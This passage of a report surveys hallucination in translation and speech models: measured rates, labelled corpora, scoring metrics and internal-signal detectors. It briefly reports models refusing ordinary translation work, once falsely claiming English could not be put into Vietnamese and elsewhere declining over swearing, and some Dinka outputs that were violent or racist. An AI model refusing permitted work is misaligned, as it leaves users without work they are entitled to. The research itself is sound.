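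The GDELT Project's *Experiments With Machine Translation* reports such a failure in another older model. The model translated a Marathi sentence about the UN human rights office in Colombia into a fluent English statement about children in the United States and a branch office of Jehovah's Witnesses.

Larger M2M models hallucinated less, but SMaLL100, the smallest model, hallucinated at an average rate of only 2.4% in low-resource directions. It was trained on equal amounts of text for every language pair, and its decoder had 3 layers, while the others had 12. The researchers suspect that a weaker decoder has to rely more on the source. Its translations were less detached from the source, but not necessarily better.

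More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained words from a list of toxic terms, and different models produced the same toxic sentences for unrelated sources. The researchers found exact matches for these sentences in the web text from which developers had built the training data. SMaLL100 had also learned some of them from its larger teacher model. The models did not consistently hallucinate more on medical texts than on Wikipedia sentences.

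### The same models with typos

The researchers also perturbed English sentences with misspellings, wrong capitals and inserted words, and had the models translate them into 31 languages. They used only the best-translated 20% of the sentences that every model translated acceptably. The table shows average hallucination rates in percent.

| Model | Natural, low-resource | Natural, mid-resource | Perturbed, low-resource | Perturbed, mid-resource |
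|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 2.35 | 0.055 | 0.213 | 0.009 |
| M2M, 418 million parameters | 15.20 | 0.254 | 0.261 | 0.140 |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 12.53 | 0.110 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| M2M, 12 billion | 11.22 | 0.034 | 0.296 | 0.017 |
| ChatGPT | – | – | 0.059 | 0.183 |

Hallucination rates were lower for perturbed input, such as sentences with typos, than for unperturbed input. This is mainly because the researchers had excluded from the perturbed test the sentences that the models already translated badly, where most natural hallucinations occur. The two tests also used different languages and counting rules. The choice of translation direction should, if anything, have raised the perturbed rates, because the models hallucinated more often when translating out of English than into it.

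The comparison still suggests that when one of these models could translate a sentence well, a small error in the input very rarely made it hallucinate. In low-resource languages, far more hallucinations appeared without any planted error. By contrast, Lee and colleagues could induce hallucinations in 73% of sentences in 2018, though they tried many insertions on each one.

ChatGPT is missing from the natural columns because the detector needed access to the model's internals. In the perturbation test, ChatGPT failed in different ways from the other models. It wrote in the wrong language, added text or declined to translate, in one case responding that an English sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese, but it never produced oscillatory output. Repeating the request fixed the vast majority of its failures, so many of them depended on chance as well as on the typo.

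### Additions by language models that translate

Companies now use large language models as translators, and some of the resulting errors are much smaller. Vasileva and Sim, who work at the commercial translation provider Language Weaver, noticed that their quality-scoring software rated some translations as good that human translators had rated as only adequate. The software had missed fluent extra text. The extra text they collected includes repetition, refusals to translate (for instance, because the source contains swearing), and unwanted text around a correct translation, such as "Certainly!" and an introduction.

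The clearest word-level hallucinations are small additions to otherwise correct translations. In translations into Italian, "a view of the sea" became a breathtaking view, and a large colour screen was described as large and bright. Neither addition looks wrong to a reader who sees only the Italian.

An extra word can also be the right choice. One model expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales" and "A&E" to the Italian for "emergency room". Another translation turned "Al's was around the corner" into a sentence about Al's shop. Human translators do this deliberately and call it explicitation. A rule that counts every word without a counterpart in the source as a hallucination would wrongly include these additions, which the source supports.

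Vasileva and Sim give no overall rate, and the counts from their sets don't measure how often customers receive invented words. In one set, 22 of 197 translations from English to Italian contained a small addition, but the set consisted of translations that annotators had commented on, and the models dated from 2023. In another set, they found 54 cases among 4,901 segments, all chosen because their quality scores were either very low or perfect.

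Language models also still produce repetitive hallucinations. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that, depending on the language pair, 60% to 80% of the hallucinated translations were oscillatory, meaning that they repeated words or phrases. The absence of such repetition in ChatGPT's output in the 2023 perturbation test is therefore not typical of language models in general.

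### Languages with very little training data

*Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and several versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. The systems translated 2,100 sentences about the COVID-19 pandemic between English and 36 other languages. In widely used languages such as Spanish and Hindi, every system produced usable translations, often of high quality.

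The results were far worse for Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. When language models translated these languages into English, they invented much of the output. In many cases, they hallucinated the translations for the whole set of medical conversations, which were mostly short sentences, such as a question about a patient's symptoms.

GPT-5.4 translated a Kanuri sentence about time limits on surveillance as "The people have ten fingers and ten toes". Other translations kept one word of the source and invented the rest. Gemini turned a sentence about compulsory face masks in Panama into one about the Panama Papers and tax evasion. The most worrying errors were on the same topic as the source. Where a Dinka sentence stated that the World Health Organization did not recommend coveralls, Gemini wrote that the organisation had not yet approved masks.

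In a small human evaluation by Bansal and colleagues, four people compared 42 of Gemini's translations from Dinka with the English references. Depending on the evaluator, they found critical errors in 38% to 60% of the translations and rated 19% to 33% as usable. Critical errors include misleading mistranslations as well as hallucinations, so these figures do not give a hallucination rate, and Bansal and colleagues did not count hallucinated words or sentences.

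OpenAI's content filters blocked 28% of GPT-5.4's translations from Dinka for reasons such as hate speech, although the source texts were about public health. Bansal and colleagues could not tell whether the model had written something hateful or the filter had misjudged harmless text. Both are plausible, since some of the unblocked translations were violent or racist.

Errors in Nigerian Fulfulde were milder and sometimes consistent. Gemini wrote "frog" in several sentences where the reference had "fever". The model seems to have learned the wrong word, which would make the error stable.

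The study used inexpensive versions of Gemini and Claude, and the leading companies have since released stronger models. Its results therefore show how widely available systems performed in mid-2026, not the best performance possible at the end of the year.

### Speech recognition

Pauses and background noise are natural perturbations of a recording because they don't change the correct transcript. Both are well-documented triggers of hallucination. Most of the evidence concerns Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 and that is still widely used.

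For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper once in April 2023 and again in May. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers looked for transcripts that were longer than what the speaker said and that differed between the two runs, then checked them by hand. They found hallucinations in 187 recordings, or 1.4%.

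The invented text usually followed an accurate transcript. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April, Whisper added an instruction about softened butter, and in May it added one about egg wash instead. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful because they contained violence, false associations such as invented names or illnesses, or false authority such as links to websites.

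The true rate was probably higher, because the method counted only hallucinations that differed between the two runs. It could easily have missed a phrase such as "Thank you for watching", which Whisper produces often.

Hallucinations occurred in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of people without it. Pauses probably explain part of the difference, as they made up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 15% of the others. In the researchers' statistical model, a difference in pauses of that size raises the odds of a hallucination by about 28%. Aphasia itself raises the odds by a further 44%, but this estimate is uncertain. Within each group, recordings with hallucinations had only slightly longer pauses than those without.

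Whisper improved during 2023, and in December only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced hallucinations. Koenecke and colleagues ran the same recordings through five competing companies' systems, found no hallucinations, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That comparison was unfair to Whisper, because they had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed, and the other systems may have failed on different ones.

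More than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers said that Whisper was prone to making up text, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2024).

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, took 80 recordings that Whisper large-v3 transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it or both. One second of added sound caused a detectable hallucination in 0.3% of cases. The rate rose to 12% with 10 seconds, 28% with 20 seconds and 45% with 30 seconds. Silence had a similar effect to noise.

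The speech was the same throughout, so the added sound must have caused these errors. But half a minute of noise is not a small change, and the smaller change had almost no effect. The researchers also counted only repeated text and phrases from a list of common hallucinations, so they would have missed an invented sentence that was neither.

Other studies use recordings without any speech, so every word in the transcript is a hallucination and nobody has to decide which words to mark. Barański and colleagues collected 301,317 such files. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) report similar tests on Whisper. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports results for newer recognisers from other developers.

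| Source | Recogniser | Audio | Files with invented text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | Everyday sounds, noise and silence | 40.3% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | Mixed non-speech audio | 86.9% |
| Zolkepli | Whisper large-v3 | Room tone | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | Whisper large-v3 | Non-speech sounds | 89.9% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Qwen3-ASR | Noise | 25.2% |
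| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Seed-ASR | Noise | 25.2% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | FunASR | Noise | 29.3% |

The newer systems' results show that the problem is not specific to OpenAI. They do not show that these systems are better than Whisper, because the tests used different audio. Even for the same Whisper model, the rate ranges from 40% to 90% across tests. The settings and counting rules probably affect the rate, as does the choice of sounds. For example, Zolkepli's rates for Whisper large-v3 rise to 100% if a lone full stop counts as output.

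The invented text is often predictable. In Barański and colleagues' data, "thank you" and "thanks for watching" accounted for 35% of hallucinations. They attribute such phrases to training on video transcripts. Zolkepli explains that Whisper's decoder is a language model, so it defaults to likely text when the audio contains little evidence.

The rates in the table don't apply to ordinary recordings, most of which contain speech. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for long repetitions and for words where a speech detector had found no speech. These failures occurred in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube audio with heavy background noise, compared with 2.9% of clips from recorded meetings, 0.05% from parliamentary speeches and 0.01% from carefully read speech. A developer who tested only on clean speech would think these failures are very rare.

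Training a recogniser not to write words when there is no speech can make it miss real speech. A version of Whisper adapted for Malay, whose training data included non-speech audio, wrote words on only 9.3% of Zolkepli's non-speech sounds. But it recovered 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for the original model. Zolkepli then trained Whisper both on audio without speech and on recordings of the phrases it most often invented. The best version wrote words on 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases.

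### Causes that observation cannot identify

If a user's sentence contains a typo and the translation contains an invented name, only rerunning the translation with the typo corrected could show whether the two are connected. The translation studies did not do this for the hallucinations they found.

Chance can also affect what a model hallucinates. Whisper hallucinated different sentences from identical recordings in April and May, so a pause in the audio cannot fully explain them. OpenAI may also have changed the service between the two runs.

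In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, 2,178 English sentences led to hallucinations when translated into Chinese, but only 5 to 19 of them also did so in each of the other target languages. The English was the same for every target language, so a typo or odd phrase in it cannot by itself have caused most of these errors. It could still have contributed in combination with the target language.

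## Corpora with word-by-word labels and the scores computed from them

Researchers need text in which someone has marked the hallucinated words, both to count those words and to test detectors. Several groups have published such corpora, and each had to decide whose text to label, what to check it against, how much of a phrase to mark and what to do when annotators disagree. These decisions affect every figure computed from the labels.

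### Five corpora

| Corpus | Text | Checked against | Size | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaDes (2022) | Wikipedia passages with some words replaced | The original passage | 10,954 words or phrases | 54.5% of them |
| HalOmi (2023) | Translations by one model | The source sentence | 2,865 sentence pairs | At least 3% of translations in every direction |
| RAGTruth (2024) | Answers, descriptions and summaries by six models | The supplied documents or data | 17,790 responses | 43.1% of responses |
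| Mu-SHROOM (2025) | Answers by language models | Facts about the world | 14 languages | Varies by language |
| SHEEP (2026) | Answers about images, by five models and by people | The image | 20,000 answers | About 10% to 13% of tokens in randomly chosen answers |

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built HaDes, the dataset presented in *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation*, by altering the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. They hid single words or names and had BERT, an older model that fills gaps in text, choose replacements, so the dataset contains no errors that a model made while writing freely. In one passage, a cyclist who raced from 1985 to 1987 was born in 1992, because BERT had replaced "died" with "born". Annotators saw both versions and decided whether the highlighted replacement was a hallucination. The researchers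 had first tried text by GPT-3, but annotators struggled to agree without an original to compare it with.

Dale and colleagues built HalOmi from translations by NLLB-200, a Meta translation model, in 18 directions. The corpus has 2,865 pairs, according to *OTTAWA* (2024), a later study that used it. Because the model rarely hallucinates in well-resourced languages, Dale and colleagues chose only 747 of these pairs purely at random. For the rest, they favored translations that automatic detectors had scored badly.

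*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. Six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, each responded to 2,965 inputs. They answered everyday questions from three passages, described restaurants and bars from database entries and reviews, or summarised news.

Mu-SHROOM succeeded the 2024 SHROOM competition. Vazquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025) report in *SemEval-2025 Task 3* that 43 teams submitted 2,618 sets of predictions. For SHEEP, the newest of the five corpora, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues collected 18,400 answers from models that read both images and text, and 1,600 answers into which people had deliberately written mistakes (*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, 2026).

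### How much of a phrase to mark

An example from RAGTruth shows how the labelling rule affects the number of hallucinated words and spans. According to the source, 3D ultrasounds are best performed between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures are between 24 and 30 weeks. A model recommended an appointment "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the annotators marked all 11 words as one span. Under the SHEEP guidelines, annotators should mark the fewest characters that someone would have to change or delete. They would probably mark only "20" and "32", so the same error would count as two hallucinated words in two spans instead of 11 words in one.

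Annotators can also read the same rule differently. In one SHEEP item, a model was asked in French what a black sheep was doing, and it described how the sheep grazed. All three annotators marked the answer as an invention, but one marked 90 characters in four pieces, another marked 111 in two pieces, and the third marked all 168.

The other corpora use different units. Judges for HaDes considered one highlighted word or phrase at a time, so their labels can't be used to calculate what share of a whole passage is hallucinated. HalOmi has labels on words, but its software treats every Chinese character as a word, so a two-character word counts twice.

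In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues marked anything the supplied material did not support, such as a claim that a restaurant accepts credit cards, and gave an extra label to unsupported claims that might be true. Spans with this extra label make up 13.5% of those marked, and users who care only about false statements can exclude them.

### How far annotators agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same label. In RAGTruth, two annotators agreed in 91.8% of cases on whether a response contained any hallucination. Span-level agreement was 78.8%, although Niu and colleagues do not explain how they counted spans that only partly overlap.

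Two people who answer yes or no by tossing coins would agree half the time. Mickus and colleagues therefore use a measure that corrects for this:

α = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs of annotators who disagree)

The agreement score is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as coin tosses would. RAGTruth's 91.8% agreement would give a score of 0.84. For SHEEP, the score was only 0.41 on randomly chosen model answers, which means that two annotators agreed in about 70% of cases. It was 0.57 on answers with human-written mistakes.

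Liu, Zhang and colleagues report 0.87 for HaDes on a similar scale. Their judges had an easier task, since the questionable words were already highlighted and the original text was next to them. They also collected four to six votes on each of 12,719 cases and discarded the 14% without a consensus. The 0.87 probably describes only the cases they kept, because the split votes on the other 14% would alone have pulled it lower.

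Discarding disputed cases gives clean labels, but it also removes the cases that are hardest for a detector. The other corpora keep them. In RAGTruth, a third review settled considerable differences between the two annotators. In HalOmi, one professional translator marked the text and a second reviewed the marks. The translators first had to score 96% on a qualification test, but Dale and colleagues report no measure of agreement, so it is hard to judge how reliable the labels are.

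SHEEP includes every annotator's marks and the share of annotators who marked each character. This format is the most informative because users can decide whether one vote out of three is enough. Annotators agreed only modestly on the exact words. In answers that a model had preselected as likely to contain errors, two annotators' marks overlapped by 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Annotators also disagreed often in Mu-SHROOM, and some teams responded by imitating a panel of annotators. Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had one language model mark spans and three others vote on them, and came first in Arabic and Basque. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a similar system and calls for a labelling scheme that handles disagreements better and accounts for the severity of errors.

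### Scoring a detector

Suppose the source is "Mike left Leeds on Monday and took his medicine along", and a model writes the 12 words in the table. The model hallucinated "Paris", "early" and "happily". A detector gives each word a score between 0 and 1, and flags words that score above 0.5.

| | Mike | left | Paris | early | on | Monday | and | happily | took | his | medicine | along |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
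| Hallucinated | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The detector flags four words and is right about two of them, "Paris" and "happily". Precision is the share of flagged words that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated words that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

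Span overlap, also called intersection over union, is the number of words that both the annotator and the detector marked, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. Accuracy is the share of all words that the detector classifies correctly.

AUROC is computed from the scores and needs no threshold. It is the share of pairs of one hallucinated and one sound word in which the hallucinated word scores higher, with ties counted as half. Here there are 3 × 9 = 27 pairs. "Paris" scores higher than all nine sound words, "happily" higher than eight and "early" higher than six, so the hallucinated word scores higher in 23 pairs.

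| Measure | Calculation | This detector | Flagging nothing | Flagging every word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2/4 | 0.50 | Undefined | 0.25 |
| Recall | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| F1 | 4/7 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Span overlap | 2/5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy | 9/12 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 23/27 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Accuracy is a poor measure because most words are not hallucinated. A detector that flags nothing is as accurate here as one that finds two of the three errors. Real detectors have the same problem. On the randomly chosen answers in SHEEP, a detector called EUQ had higher accuracy than a version of another detector, HalluShift++ (79% against 66%), but a lower F1 (0.20 against 0.28). Their published scores imply that 10% to 13% of the tokens were labeled as hallucinated, so a detector that flagged nothing would have had an accuracy of at least 87%, higher than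 either.

F1 also has a weakness, because it depends on how common hallucinations are. If the detector in the example caught the same two thirds of hallucinated words and wrongly flagged the same two ninths of sound ones, but only 3% of words were hallucinated, its precision would fall from 0.50 to 0.08 and its F1 from 0.57 to 0.15. Its AUROC would stay the same. This makes AUROC better for comparing detectors across corpora, but it can make a detector look useful even when most of the words it flags are sound.

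When hallucinations are common, a detector that flags everything can get a misleadingly high F1. The published results for HaDes imply that about 47% of its test cases are hallucinations, so flagging every case would give an F1 of 0.64. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested two simple classifiers that scored lower, at 0.60 and 0.56, although both were right more than half the time. A classifier based on BERT scored 0.71.

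For a single answer, span overlap equals F1 / (2 − F1), so it contains the same information as F1 but gives lower numbers. Ballout, Jansma and colleagues (2025) explain in *FunghiFunghi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* that Mu-SHROOM uses span overlap together with a correlation between the detector's scores and the share of annotators who marked each character. The correlation rewards a detector for giving intermediate scores where annotators disagree. Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, report an average overlap of 0.53 and an average correlation of 0.57 for a high-ranking system in the competition. For a single answer, an overlap of 0.53 would correspond to an F1 of 0.69.

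A detector's score depends on the unit being scored as much as on the formula. Niu and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 to find hallucinations in RAGTruth. Its F1 was 0.79 for deciding whether a response contained a hallucination, but 0.53 when they compared its marks with the annotators' character by character. For GPT-4-turbo, which they prompted without training, F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.28. Many later users of the corpus skip the harder task of locating the hallucinated text. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, computes all its scores per response, so it does not use the positions of the marked words.

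### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Planting errors helps because a model's own hallucinations can be rare and unevenly distributed. The models in SHEEP, for example, seldom misread text or miscounted objects, so a random sample contains few such cases. Mickus and colleagues asked writers to imitate the style of a language model and include one type of mistake in each answer, with the four main types in equal numbers. The writers produced 400 answers, and the researchers translated each into the corpus's other three languages and corrected the translations by hand. Such a corpus does not depend on any one model, so it may also remain useful after today's models are obsolete.

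To check whether the planted errors are a fair test, the researchers used ten models as detectors in four languages. They compared the resulting 40 F1 scores on human-written answers with the scores on answers from each of the five models. The correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.92, about as high as the correlations between scores on different models' answers. This is encouraging, but differences between languages may account for some of the correlation, and the ten detectors came from only three model families.

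The planted errors also appear to be easier to detect. The detector Gemma 3 labeled 66% of the human-written answers correctly, compared with 46% to 57% of the answers from each model. Annotators agreed more often on the human-written answers too, perhaps because people who plant mistakes usually make them easy to find. A high score on planted errors may therefore overstate how well a detector would do in practice.

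A more specific limitation of HaDes is that its errors come from altering correct text. *UHGEval* (2023), which introduces a benchmark for Chinese models, argues that such errors have a different distribution from those in a model's free output. The way Liu, Zhang and colleagues made HaDes supports this. They used BERT to replace each phrase with one of the same number of tokens, so the corpus contains no added clauses or invented sentences. BERT also used the words on both sides of the gap, whereas a chat model writes from left to right and continues from its own mistakes. Snel and Oh, who studied the first token of each hallucinated span in RAGTruth, report that the median span there is six to eight tokens long, depending on the model.

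Dale and colleagues provide the best evidence that artificial errors can mislead. They weakened the connection between the source and the translation inside NLLB-200 to make the model hallucinate more, and had translators label the results the same way as the natural translations. They then tested detectors on both sets. The table shows scores for whole sentences on a version of AUROC that also accounts for the severity of the hallucination.

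| Detector | Natural errors | Induced errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave its translation | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Contribution of the source to the translation | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| LaBSE, which compares the meaning of the two sentences | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| XNLI, which checks whether each sentence implies the other | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The first two detectors use signals inside the translation model. The second does better than the first on induced errors but worse on natural ones, so a developer who chose between them using induced errors would pick the worse detector for natural errors. The ranking still reversed when Dale and colleagues matched the two sets for error type, text origin and translation direction. The reversal makes sense because they had induced the errors by reducing the influence of the source sentence, which the second detector measures.

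LaBSE and XNLI read only the finished text, and LaBSE stays well ahead in both columns. This fits the results from SHEEP, where the ten detectors judged finished answers. Planted errors therefore seem more suitable for comparing detectors that read finished text than those that use a model's internal signals. When a person writes an error, no model produces internal signals that a detector could use.

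### One set of labels, several hallucination rates

In the sentence about Mike, 25% of the words are hallucinated. They form two spans, "Paris early" and "happily", so there are about 17 spans per 100 words. The share of responses with a hallucination is 100%. All three figures are correct, and each could appear in a paper as the hallucination rate.

The figures for RAGTruth differ just as widely. Annotators marked at least one hallucinated span in 43.1% of the responses, and 14,289 spans in total, or 0.8 per response and about 0.6 per 100 words. If a typical span is about seven tokens, or roughly five words, about 3% of all words are hallucinated. The true share is higher if some spans are very long.

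The choice of rate can change which model looks best. Every model in the table responded to the same 2,965 inputs. The last column covers only the descriptions of businesses, which had the most hallucinations.

| Model | Responses with a hallucination | Hallucinated spans | Spans per 100 words, business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 401 | 533 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 406 | 485 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 1,677 | 3,799 | 1.53 |
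| Mistral 7B | 1,953 | 3,562 | 1.51 |

Mistral hallucinated in more responses than Llama 2 but produced fewer hallucinated spans. GPT-4 had fewer spans than GPT-3.5 but slightly more responses with at least one. In the business descriptions, GPT-4 also had fewer spans, 354 compared with 384, but more per 100 words because its descriptions were shorter.

Much of GPT-4's rate in the last column comes from one labelling decision. Some database fields were empty, and models often treated an empty field as a "no", writing, for instance, that a restaurant did not take reservations. Niu and colleagues counted this as hallucination, and such cases make up 209 of GPT-4's 354 spans but only 69 of GPT-3.5's 384. Without them, GPT-4's rate falls to about 0.11 per 100 words, below GPT-3.5's, which falls to about 0.15.

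Comparisons between corpora are even less reliable. Rates per response depend on length, because a longer text has more opportunities for error. If each word had an independent 0.6% chance of starting a hallucinated span, 26% of 50-word responses and 70% of 200-word responses would contain at least one. Rates per word depend on the labelling rule.

How researchers choose the text can matter more than either. In the first rounds of labelling for HaDes, about 90% of the replacements were hallucinations. Liu, Zhang and colleagues then selected later cases to balance the two labels, so the final 54.5% reflects this selection and does not estimate how often any model hallucinates. The rates in HalOmi are also too high for ordinary translation, because the researchers looked for bad translations. Only the 747 pairs they drew at random could give an unbiased rate, and there are about 40 of these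 for each of the 18 translation directions.

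## Signals inside the model as it writes a hallucinated word

As a model writes, it produces logits, hidden states and attention weights that don't appear in the finished text. If one of these signals marked hallucinated words, a program could flag a doubtful word before the model finishes the sentence. But it is hard to know what a signal measures. It may indicate that a word lacks support, or only that the model had several good words to choose from or that the word comes late in the text.

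### How much a word draws on the source

If a translation model writes about friendly hotel staff when the source is about a train timetable, one would expect it to have ignored the source. Contribution analysis tests this by dividing the credit for an output word among the source tokens and the words already written. Xu and colleagues used a form called layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network:

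1. Give the output word a total relevance of 1.
2. Divide each unit's relevance among the units in the layer below that raised its value, in proportion to how much they raised it. If a unit with a relevance of 0.6 received +3, +1 and −2 from three units, they get 0.45, 0.15 and 0.
3. Repeat this for every layer, down to the input tokens.
4. Add up the relevance of the source tokens, and separately that of the words already written. The two sums always add up to 1.

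The source had a slightly higher share of the relevance in the hallucinations from the perturbation test than in the model's sound translations of the original sentences, by about 0.1, so the model had not simply ignored the source. But this relevance fell on fewer source tokens, mostly near the beginning of the sentence, even when the typos were elsewhere.

The relevant part of the source also hardly changed from one output word to the next in hallucinations, whereas it does change in a sound translation. Suppose a source has three tokens, with relevance 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for one output word and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for the next. The cosine similarity of these two lists is 0.26, while identical lists would score 1. Xu and colleagues averaged this similarity over the whole output and called it staticity. It was 2.2 standard deviations higher in fluent hallucinations than in sound translations,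 and 3.2 higher in repetitive ones. When they used attention weights instead of relevance, fluent hallucinations appeared less static than sound translations, so attention is a poor substitute.

They then trained a detector with fewer than 400 parameters on about 1,000 translations of perturbed sentences. Its inputs were staticity and the relevance of the first and last source tokens. They tested it on translations of unaltered TED talks and European Union legislation. Three annotators had labelled these translations. The table shows AUROC.

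| Detector | English to Chinese | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.965 | 0.914 |
| The same measures computed from attention | 0.686 | 0.701 |
| Probability the model gave its translation | 0.498 | 0.377 |
| LASER, which compares the meaning of source and translation | 0.753 | 0.895 |

The detector had learned only from perturbed input, so natural hallucinations and hallucinations under perturbation must have similar internal patterns in these models. This doesn't mean a typo would have changed the natural hallucinations.

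The result also provides little evidence about single words. The annotators separately labeled 89 translations that had a few unfaithful phrases, and the test counted all of them as non-hallucinations. Hallucinations were also far more common in the test data than in ordinary use. When the researchers ran the detector on 10,000 random news sentences, 9 of the 20 highest-scoring translations were hallucinations.

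*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* reached a different conclusion about the source's total share. Its method, ALTI+, splits each layer's output into a sum of vectors, one for each input token, and assigns a token a larger share the closer its vector is to the total. Multiplying these shares through the layers gives each input token's share in the model's output. The source's share dropped sharply during hallucinations. The researchers had caused these by inserting an unknown token among the words the model had already written, whereas Xu and colleagues had altered the source. This may explain the disagreement, although the two methods also calculate shares differently.

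The source's share was also much lower when a small M2M-100 model translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than when it translated into French or Spanish. This fits the high hallucination rates of such models in languages with little training data.

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) tested ALTI+ on natural hallucinations in translations that Guerreiro and colleagues had collected. A low source share identified fully detached translations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.987. For all hallucinations together, its AUROC was 0.849, barely above the 0.830 for the probability of the translation. LaBSE, which uses only the finished text, scored 0.985 for fully detached translations and 0.917 for all hallucinations.

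ALTI+ was weaker on partial hallucinations, probably because Dale and colleagues averaged the source's share over all the output words, and a few unsupported words barely change that average. The scores of translations that were strongly but not fully detached from the source formed two groups, one similar to the scores of full hallucinations and the other to those of ordinary errors.

This work on contributions is now mainly of historical interest. It used dedicated translation models, which process the source in a separate encoder. The detectors judged whole translations, although contribution analysis gives a value for every word.

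### Entropy at the first false word

Calculating the entropy for each token takes almost no extra computation. Snel and Oh tested it on the RAGTruth responses from Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. They ran the responses through the models again to get the logits, then checked how well various measures separated hallucinated tokens from the others.

For the first token of a hallucinated span, entropy had an AUROC of nearly 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens in the span, no measure based on logits did much better than guessing.

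This is probably because the model treats its own error as part of the text it has to continue. In the earlier example, the entropy after "Mike left" was 0.93 bits. Suppose the model samples "Paris" and continues with "the capital of". If the probability of "France" is now 99%, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits, even though "France" is hallucinated.

Most hallucinated tokens come after the first token of the error. In a typical span of seven tokens, six do. Entropy could therefore flag the start of an error, but it can't show where the error ends.

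Even as an alarm, entropy would be imprecise, because it is also high where several words would be equally correct, such as "left" and "departed". With an AUROC of 0.8, a threshold that catches 70% of the first tokens of hallucinated spans will typically also flag about a quarter of the tokens that aren't hallucinated. RAGTruth has about 0.6 hallucinated spans per 100 words. At that rate, if each word were one token, the threshold would produce about 0.4 correct alarms at the start of a span and 24 false alarms per 100 words. How well entropy worked also varied widely between responses.

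### Comparing internal states with and without the documents

Entropy measures how many continuations seemed likely, not whether the source supports the chosen one. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, June 2026) describes a detector that checks for this support more directly in answers based on supplied documents. The detector processes each answer twice, once after the question and the documents and once after the question alone. If a word depends on the documents, removing them should change how a model represents that word.

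Let h_i be the final layer's vector at answer token i. The change is

Δh_i = h_i (with documents) − h_i (without documents)

A supported word can show little change of its own if an earlier word has already brought the fact into the answer. If an answer first states that Mike was in Leeds and later refers to "the city", the second mention depends on the documents through the first. CORTEX therefore also computes a residual:

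c_i = Δh_i − Σ_{j<i} α_ij Δh_j

Here α_ij is the attention from token i to the earlier answer token j. Furumai and colleagues trained a small network on labelled answers to turn Δh_i and c_i into a score. A last step smooths the scores by assuming a 0.7% chance that the label changes from one token to the next.

The table shows results with Qwen3-8B on the question-answering part of RAGTruth and on HalluRAG, a set of answers based on Wikipedia. Average precision is the detector's precision averaged over different levels of recall. Random guessing would score roughly the same as the share of hallucinated tokens, which appears to be about 0.05 in RAGTruth and 0.27 in HalluRAG.

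| Detector | RAGTruth, average precision | RAGTruth, AUROC | HalluRAG, average precision | HalluRAG, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbability of each token | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| SAPLMA, a probe on hidden states | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| RAGLens, which selects features of hidden states | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| CORTEX | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

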